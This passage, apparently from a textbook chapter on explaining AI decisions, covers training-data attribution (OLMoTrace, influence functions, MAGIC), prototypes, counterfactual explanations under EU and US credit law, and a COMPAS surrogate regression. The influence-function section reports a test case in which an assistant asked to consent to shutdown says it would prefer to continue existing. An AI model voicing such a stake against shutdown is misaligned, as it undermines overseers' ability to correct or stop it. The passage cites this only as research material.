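By the end of 2026, both large teams had moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's group now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting and explaining unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their text is less useful. Some newer tools translate a network's activity directly into written descriptions without building a graph, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

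Some researchers also question whether neurons were ever as hard to interpret as most of the field believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of the earlier confusion on weak tools and on design faults in the image model that supplied the classic examples. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable. From preliminary checks of the newer Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main job. The figure depends on how much weak activity is counted and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

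Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then tested them on practical tasks. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. If such results hold for larger models, researchers could trace steps through the network's own neurons without a replacement model, though they would still need example texts to work out what each neuron does.

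## Existing data points: the training documents behind a language model's answer

An attribution graph shows some of the steps by which a language model reaches an answer, but not which documents it learned them from. OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), once wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". A reader who asks which training documents are behind that sentence could mean the documents that contain the same words, or the documents the model needed in order to give the answer. Both kinds of document are existing data points. Ai2's search tool OLMoTrace finds the first kind, and influence functions estimate which documents belong to the second.

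### OLMoTrace: documents with the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that compares an answer with everything the model was trained on. For the largest OLMo model, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. Find every passage of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence or be part of a longer match.
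2. Keep the most distinctive passages. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a passage's tokens in the training data and keeps the passages with the lowest products. Two rare words that each make up one token in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁰, so they beat three common words at one in 100, which give 10⁻⁶. The number of passages kept is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
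4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt plus the answer.

The first step would be hopelessly slow if the program read through the data each time. Ai2 therefore built an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose the data consisted only of "the tower opened for the fair". The sorted list would be:

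- fair
- for the fair
- opened for the fair
- the fair
- the tower opened for the fair
- tower opened for the fair

To look up "opened for the king", the program finds where the phrase would go in the list, just after "opened for the fair". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. Here it is "opened for the". The program repeats this from each token of the answer. Starting from "for" gives "for the", which it drops because the longer match already contains it. Each lookup repeatedly halves the list, so searching trillions of entries takes about forty comparisons. In a test on 98 answers with an average of 458 tokens, the search took 4.5 seconds per answer.

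The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. A person rated their relevance from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.9 and the top five an average of 1.4. Liu and colleagues later adjusted the settings using ratings by the language model GPT-4o, whose average rating for the top five rose from 1.28 to 1.50.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have read about the Space Needle in hundreds of differently worded pages and might have written the same sentence without the matching one. When OLMo solved a competition maths problem, one line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, also appeared in the training data. The model could have memorised that line, but anyone who works out the number might write it the same way. A match also need not be the original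 source. OLMoTrace linked "I'm going on an adventure" in a story by OLMo to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, although the line is well known from a film.

The absence of a match also proves little, because a paraphrase shares few long passages with its source. Renaming the variables in computer code causes the same problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of 7 tokens, but on extracts longer than 15 tokens it was about 30 to 45 points worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable breaks the matching text into shorter pieces, which many unrelated files also contain.

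### Influence functions: documents that change the answer

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and compare the answers. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and it would take billions of training runs to test every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

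I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training document and θ is the model's trained parameters. The function f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer, and the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the document's text. The gradients ∇f(θ) and ∇L(z, θ) list how fast f and L change as each parameter increases. The formula has a minus sign because training lowers the loss.

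H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into an estimated shift of the parameters. Where the average loss curves sharply, one document can shift the parameters only a little, because a larger shift would make the model much worse on the rest of the data. The raised T means that the program multiplies each parameter's shift by that parameter's effect on f and adds the results.

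A positive score means an extra copy of the document would make the answer more likely. Multiplying the score by −1/N estimates the effect of removing one of N documents.

For example, a very simple car-pricing model might have one parameter, θ, and predict that price for every car. The loss for a car is half the squared difference between θ and the sale price, so training on 100 sales sets θ to the average, say 9,000 euros. For a car that sold for 12,000 euros, the gradient of the loss is 9,000 − 12,000 = −3,000. The curvature is 1 and f is θ, so the influence is 3,000 and the estimated effect of removing the car is −3,000/100 = −30 euros. The true average of the other 99 cars is 8,969.70 euros, a change of −30.30. The estimate is slightly off because the formula extrapolates linearly from a very small change.

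### Making the formula usable on large models

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers and represents each layer with two small tables, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, then corrects their combination with one number per weight. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and therefore 4 million weights, it needs about 21 million numbers instead of 16 trillion. The researchers also excluded the attention layers and added a constant, called damping, to ensure that the approximated H has an inverse.

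The other obstacle was computing the gradient of every document, which takes about as much computation as training the model did. One solution was to consider only the 10,000 text sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. This is quick but misses documents that make a similar point in different words. The researchers therefore also compressed the gradients of many answers so that one pass through the data could serve them all. Even then, they scanned only a fraction of the training data, about 10 million sequences.

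### Larger models and abstract similarity

In one test case, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences only shared words with this reply. One was about coalition politics in Israel and contained the phrase "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. These had a similar theme to the reply but few words in common with it, so OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches, could not have found them.

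Grosse and colleagues found the same trend in programming, mathematics and questions in other languages. But a training sentence's influence depended heavily on word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a sentence had a substantial influence only if it mentioned the presidency first and then George Washington's name. When the name came first, the influence fell almost to zero.

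No single document accounted for an answer. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means one more copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No sequence reached 1 for any of the eight answers they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The top 1 per cent of sequences made up 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, so a list of ten documents leaves out most of what contributed to the answer.

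The analysis covered smaller models before fine-tuning, a stage of additional training, while the assistant's replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. The analysis therefore shows what could have enabled a model to produce such a reply, but not why the assistant produced it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models that have undergone both pretraining and fine-tuning.

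### Are the estimates right?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores for image classifiers with the effects of actual retraining. They removed one influential training picture at a time, trained the network further without it and measured the change in the loss on a test picture. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for a network with 50 layers. The results also depended on the test picture and on whether training had penalised large weights. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both pictures tested.

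The retraining results were themselves unreliable on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing any photographs, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.68. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph from a million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that most of the mismatch comes from three main differences between the formula and retraining, rather than from error. A network retrained from a random start can end up with quite different parameters, whereas the formula considers only small changes to the existing ones. Damping keeps the estimate even closer to the trained model. Most networks haven't finished improving when training stops, so further training changes them whether or not anyone removes an example.

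According to Bae and colleagues, the formula instead estimates how the model would change if it lost one example but otherwise kept its parameters and predictions close to their current values. The estimates matched that quantity well. This is a good defence of using the formula to find mislabelled examples, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a model trained without a certain document would have said. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC only against this substitute and leave open how well it reflects real training.

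Retraining also has no single correct result, because the same data can produce different models depending on the random starting values and the order of the examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the range of possible outputs depends on the data. It also derives influence functions without the usual assumption that the loss has a single lowest point, which does not hold for neural networks.

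*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) takes the opposite approach and fixes every random choice, so that a given data set always produces the same model. It calculates each document's influence exactly by working backwards through all the training steps and adding up how the document's weight affected the final model. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training examples, retrained the model and compared the actual loss with the predicted one, then repeated this for other random subsets.

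| Model | Rank correlation with retraining, MAGIC | Earlier methods, including EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | 0.96 | 0.25 at best |
| Language model (Gemma-2B, fine-tuning only) | 0.97 | No better than chance |

This is the strongest evidence so far that influence can predict the results of retraining deep networks, and that approximations that use less computation often don't. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one calculation also covers every possible subset of the data. But MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and training sometimes has to be modified so that its results vary smoothly with the data. The main drawback is that each answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is practical for a short fine-tuning run, but not for a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens.

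### Do influential documents state the fact?

Someone who asks where an answer came from usually expects documents that say the same thing. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether influence functions find such documents. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If a model lost an ability as a result, the removed sentences were probably the source of that ability, and a good method should rank them highly.

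For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the same grammatical pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, while plain BM25 reached 100 per cent. Many of the sentences without such a word were still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were harder. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26 per cent did for a model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

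The method may be only partly at fault. Removing the sentences that state the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the model could often answer correctly without them. The model may partly rely on how common a name is, in which case a sentence that merely mentions Paris does have some influence on its answer.

Invented facts leave no such doubt about the source. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on made-up rules, for example that a new function always returns the same value. When only one document stated each rule, EK-FAC ranked that document first in 70 per cent of cases. When 50 documents stated each rule in different ways, EK-FAC placed only 45 per cent of them in its top 50. TRAK, a method that approximates the network with a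 linear model, fell from about 90 per cent to less than 10. BM25 did well throughout, because the functions had unique names.

Yu and colleagues found that a few words in each document carry the relevant information and that averaging over the whole text drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

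where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). A model that has learned a fact well may predict the crucial word with a probability of 0.99, which shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds version. Using the log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

They also tested the change on an existing set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, the change increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Simple changes to the formula can therefore make the rankings much more useful, even though the approximation of H is still rough.

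The methods disagree so much that a person could choose whichever one supports a claim about whose data mattered, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out. This would be a serious problem if such scores determined how much a company paid writers.

### Nearest neighbours, prototypes and criticisms

For some models, existing data points completely explain a prediction. A nearest-neighbour model might price a car by averaging the prices of the three most similar cars already sold. If those cars sold for 8,500, 9,000 and 9,500 euros, the model predicts 9,000 euros. A buyer who sees the three sales knows exactly where that price came from and can question only how the model measures similarity.

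A program can also find neighbours for a neural network, namely the training examples that produce the most similar activity inside it. But the network doesn't use those examples to make its prediction, so they may have had little effect on that prediction. Yu and colleagues got poor results in every setting when they ranked documents by how similar their last-layer activity was.

Prototypes summarise a whole data set instead of explaining one prediction. A set of typical examples can give the impression that everything is typical, so Been Kim and colleagues added criticisms in 2016, which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data. It then calculates for each point

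average similarity to all the data − average similarity to the prototypes

and picks criticisms from the points where the result is furthest from zero.

Suppose a dealer has six hatchbacks, three estate cars and one sports car, with a similarity of 1 between cars of the same type and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two hatchbacks and an estate car. The difference between a type's share of all the cars and its share of the prototypes is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 for hatchbacks, 0.3 − 0.33 = −0.03 for estate cars and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for sports cars. The sports car has the largest difference, so it becomes the criticism. If the dealer applies the method only to the cars that a pricing model puts in its cheapest band, the prototypes show which cars the model usually prices in that band, and the criticisms show where to look for odd cases.

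### Classifiers with built-in prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), makes its decisions using prototypes, which are patches stored from training photographs. To identify a bird, the network compares each patch of the photograph with prototypes such as the red crest of a cardinal. It multiplies the similarity of each prototype's best match by a weight and adds up the results for each species. If the crest has a similarity of 5 and the black face 2, both with a weight of 1, they add 7 points to the score for "cardinal". The prototypes are both data points and model internals, and the final sum is as easy to check as the car-pricing formula.

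The similarity scores are harder to check because an ordinary neural network computes them. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that tiny changes to a photograph, including those caused by JPEG compression, could make ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike to a person, because it compares the network's internal numbers for the patches. Later designs, such as PIP-Net from 2023, try to reduce this mismatch. PIP-Net is trained on pairs of altered copies of the same picture to assign matching patches to the same prototype. This makes its prototypes more consistent, but a network still judges the similarity.

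### The same techniques for features, data and components

Zhang and colleagues see overlap between attribution to features, to training data and to components. For example, influence functions use gradients, as some heat maps do, and leave-one-out retraining resembles removing a word from a sentence. Zhang's group sorts the methods into three shared techniques and counts Shapley methods as perturbation, which means changing something and measuring the effect.

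| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, one item at a time | Covering part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining | Changing the activity of one component |
| Perturbation, averaged over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient heat maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

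The bottom row shows a close parallel. The datamodels method fits a linear model to the effects of including or leaving out training examples, as LIME does with features. But for each combination, LIME only reruns the finished model, while datamodels has to train a new one. This extra computation is why so much of the research on training data is about avoiding retraining, which feature attribution rarely requires.

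If two documents state the same fact, removing only one may leave the answer unchanged, so both can seem unimportant, just as permutation importance understated the importance of duplicate heart-rate readings. Likewise, an analyst can address this by removing both documents together.

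## Synthetic data points: a refused phone contract in Vienna

Most counterfactuals are synthetic data points that a program makes by altering a real case, whereas the training documents behind a chatbot's answer exist before anyone asks for them. In February 2025, in a dispute over a 10-euro-a-month mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union described an explanation much like a counterfactual.

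A phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached its assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. It also gave CK a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

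According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the regulation. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged this decision before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

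### The ruling as a choice between outputs

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum information CK should get. The list covered CK's own data and three kinds of output.

| Item on the expert's list | Kind of output |
|---|---|
| The mathematical formula, and the intervals within which different data get the same value | Model internals |
| The value CK received for each factor | Feature summary |
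| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's | Existing data points |

The last item was meant to let CK check the others. With enough scores from the same rule, CK could see whether the agency used the formula it disclosed.

The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that the regulation gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which personal data it used. Neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because they are not concise and intelligible enough.

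The Court of Justice then suggested that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is worded more strongly, saying that such an explanation "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment permits a national court to accept this kind of explanation but doesn't oblige anyone to provide one.

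In terms of output types, the judgment rejects unreadable model internals and accepts a description of how the result depends on the input. A counterfactual fits that description, but so does a feature summary such as a curve showing how CK's score changes as one feature varies. The words "different result" suggest a counterfactual, since an application for a phone contract can only be accepted or refused. Because the judgment describes the formula it rejects as "complex", a formula as short as the one in the hand-worked loan refusal might well be intelligible enough.

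The court reasoned that people can't effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision without understanding why it went against them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation and proposed that companies offer counterfactuals anyway. The court disagreed about the law, but the explanation it described is close to the one they proposed.

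### What the court left open

The judges struck down an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must now show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The judges did not say whose interests should prevail. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, asks which authority would be responsible for a global business and whether it would have the expertise to understand the secret.

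It also points out that explaining a black box may be slow and the result only approximate. This problem is smaller for counterfactuals, because the agency can check them by running the model. But the judges did not say which variations to report or how many, and those choices largely determine whether a counterfactual is useful.

Later decisions have filled some of the gaps. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) warned credit agencies through their trade association that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough. It said that agencies had to explain the individual case and could be fined if they didn't.

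The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied this standard to the credit agency KSV1870 in September. An energy supplier had sent a man a welcome email and then, within the same minute, a refusal based on the agency's score. When he asked for an explanation, the agency listed its variables and stated that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority found this worthless, since no other effect is possible. It was also obvious that unpaid bills lower a credit score and that owning property raises it. The man still couldn't tell how much different data would have changed the result. The authority gave the agency four weeks to disclose which data and statistical principles it had used and how each input affected the score. The agency could still appeal.

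Courts in Austria and Germany have also limited who can demand an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, held in June that a person has this right only if an automated decision has actually been made and significantly affects them, not merely because someone might use the score.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view on 21 October 2026 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, but made it easier for customers to prove that a score was decisive. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, the court presumes this if the customer shows that the agency sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The agency then has to rebut the presumption.

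SCHUFA had sent the man in this case a table of scores, with a rating from "++" to "–" for each type of data. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent across enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference. The judges held that SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighted the types of data, and why the scores differed so much. But they found no right under the GDPR to information about how scientifically reliable a score is. They set aside the lower court's ruling for other reasons, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four such cases must be heard again in Dresden.

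The Austrian authority and the German court both used the Vienna judgment as their standard, but neither specifically required a counterfactual. The effect of each input and the weighting of data types are closer to a feature summary.

### How a program searches for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues describe the search as the minimisation of a sum with two terms:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

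Here x is the original record, x′ the changed one, f the model and y′ the target score. The first term is large when the changed record's score is far from the target. The second is the distance between the two records, so it keeps the changes small. λ sets the balance between the terms. The program starts with a low λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

This search resembles training a neural network, except that it adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed. The same optimisation programs can therefore do both. They need the model's gradients, so the company that owns the model can run the search easily, while an outsider may have to try many inputs instead.

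Suppose a phone company uses the formula

score = 20 + 10 × income + 2 × years at current address

with monthly income in thousands of euros, and accepts customers with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns 1,800 euros and has lived at the same address for two years scores 20 + 18 + 4 = 42. Eight more points would be enough. The applicant could get them with 800 euros more income or four more years at the address.

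Which change is smaller depends on how the program compares euros with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ. If five customers have lived at their addresses for 1, 2, 6, 10 and 15 years, the median is 6. Their distances from it are 5, 4, 0, 4 and 9 years, and the MAD is the median of those distances, 4 years. If the MAD for income is 500 euros, the extra income has a distance of 800/500 = 1.6 and the extra years have a distance of 4/4 = 1, so the program changes the years.

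| λ | Years at address in the best solution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.88 | 43.75 |
| 0.1 | 5.69 | 49.38 |
| 1 | 5.97 | 49.94 |

With a low λ, the program returns a small change even if the score remains poor. As λ rises, the solution approaches six years but always stays slightly below, because gaining the last fraction of a point improves the result less than the extra distance worsens it. A company that tells applicants the result should therefore aim a little above the threshold and check the decision, since an applicant with 49.94 points would still be refused.

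### The choice of distance

Other measures of distance give the same applicant different advice.

| Measure of distance | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, with income in thousands of euros | 800 euros more income |
| Sum of the changes, with income in euros | Four more years |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its MAD | Four more years |
| Sum of the squares of those scaled changes | 225 euros more income and 2.9 more years |

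The first two rows differ only in the unit of income, which shouldn't affect the advice. Dividing by the MAD removes the unit's effect. Squaring the changes penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones, so the program spreads the change over both features.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effects with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for a record with an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted grade well below average.

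| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Sum of changes divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is impossible, since American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as small without scaling. The last answer is the easiest to communicate because only the exam score changes.

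### Requirements for a useful counterfactual

The sum of scaled changes favours answers with few changes, but these can still be unrealistic. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students, and the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within its range in the training data. One woman's counterfactual was that an insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a risk score of 0.51.

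Limits on individual features don't guarantee a plausible combination. A record with an age of 19 and 15 years of work experience could satisfy every limit. The problem is worse for images, where a search can change the predicted class by altering many pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Wachter and colleagues note that these changes, known as adversarial perturbations, are also counterfactuals, and that the altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. They conclude that counterfactuals can't yet reliably explain image classifiers.

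The applicant can extend the time at the current address only by waiting, which doesn't help someone who wants a phone this year. If the program holds that feature fixed, it returns a counterfactual with an income of 2,600 euros instead. Whether reaching that income is easier depends on the person, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals. One way to find them is to start the search from different random points, because with complex models the search often ends at different solutions.

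Restricting counterfactuals to feasible changes can also hide what a prediction depended on. For the two black students in the law school example, every search that allowed only valid values for race changed it to white. The students can't change their race, but the result shows that the network's prediction depended on it. A company that excluded race from the search for that reason would have removed this evidence. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may therefore need different counterfactuals from one who wants to reapply.

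### Objections and replies

Even the simple phone formula has endless counterfactuals. An income of 2,400 euros with three years at the address gives exactly 50 points, and so does 2,200 euros with four years. A company could choose whichever counterfactual embarrasses it least. Offering several helps, but the company still selects them. The company would find it harder to manipulate the selection if it had to disclose how it measured distance and which features it held fixed, or if an authority could run its own searches.

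A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged also doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. Race never changed in the white students' counterfactuals, although the same network used race. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and think statistics on many decisions are a better way to find systematic bias.

A more basic objection is that the search changes features separately, while in reality they often change together. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays 2,600 euros. The years at the address fall to zero, the score is 20 + 26 + 0 = 46, and the company refuses again. The original counterfactual was correct about the model but bad advice for this applicant, who would need 3,000 euros after a move.

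Wachter and colleagues reply that a causal model of how features affect one another would be difficult to build and to explain to the public. They add that finding errors in the data doesn't require one. If the applicant really earns 2,600 euros and the agency recorded 1,800 by mistake, correcting the record changes only the income, so the counterfactual shows that the error caused the refusal. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but not of using them to plan a move. For planning, the company could at least take features known to be linked and change them together, as Wachter and colleagues suggest for income and career.

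Advice can also become outdated when the company retrains its model. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 2,600 euros after a year without moving, which gives 20 + 26 + 6 = 52 points under the old formula. If the retrained formula starts at 15 instead of 20, the score is only 47. Such changes are common in practice. Hubrig notes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model when the German judges ruled on it. Wachter and colleagues promise only to show what would change the result under the current model. A company could go further and honour its advice for a fixed period. Retraining makes no difference to someone who disputes a past refusal, because the relevant model is the one that made the decision.

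Companies object that counterfactuals can reveal trade secrets. A single counterfactual reveals little, but the two simplest ones in the phone example show that 800 euros of income count as much as four years at an address. With enough of them, a competitor could reconstruct the formula. This is a reason to limit how many counterfactuals a company must give, but it conflicts with the applicant's interest in having several.

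### Principal reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

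Such a notice is a very brief feature summary that lists, without numbers, the features that counted most against the applicant. According to the commentary, a lender with a scoring system can choose these features by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants.

Suppose a lender used the phone company's formula, and the applicant had 18 points for income and 4 for years at the address. Compared with people who barely pass, who average 20 and 10, the applicant falls short by 2 and 6, so the main reason is years at the address. Compared with all applicants, who average 26 and 10, the shortfalls are 8 and 6, so the main reason is income. As with Shapley values, the explanation depends on the reference group. Neither version would show how much more income or time at the address the applicant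 needs, but a counterfactual would.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. In its view, a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for vague or inaccurate reasons, and it can't just tick the closest item on a sample form if that wasn't the real reason. The circulars interpret a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation, so lenders must give specific reasons whatever the status of the guidance.

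### The explanation right in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In a case like CK's, that organisation could be the phone operator and not only the credit agency. Unlike the GDPR right, which applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

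The Act's duties for these high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so its practical effect before that date is uncertain. The "main elements" of a decision could mean the most important features, a counterfactual or both. According to Data Protection Report, the first case a national court referred to the Court of Justice under the Act concerns a right of this kind.

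## Surrogate models: approximating the COMPAS risk score

Outsiders who want to understand a secret score often have only a list of people and their scores, but they can fit a surrogate model to that list. The best-known case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of scores that US courts and jails use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, reports that the scores come from 137 questions and that race is not one of them. According to equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the questions assess a person's needs.

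### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 count as low. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether a score was above "low".

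| Feature | Effect on the log odds of a medium or high score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.526 |
| Under 25 | +1.308 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 |
| Black | +0.477 |
| Female | +0.221 |
| Each prior offence | +0.269 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.311 |
| Reoffended within two years | +0.686 |

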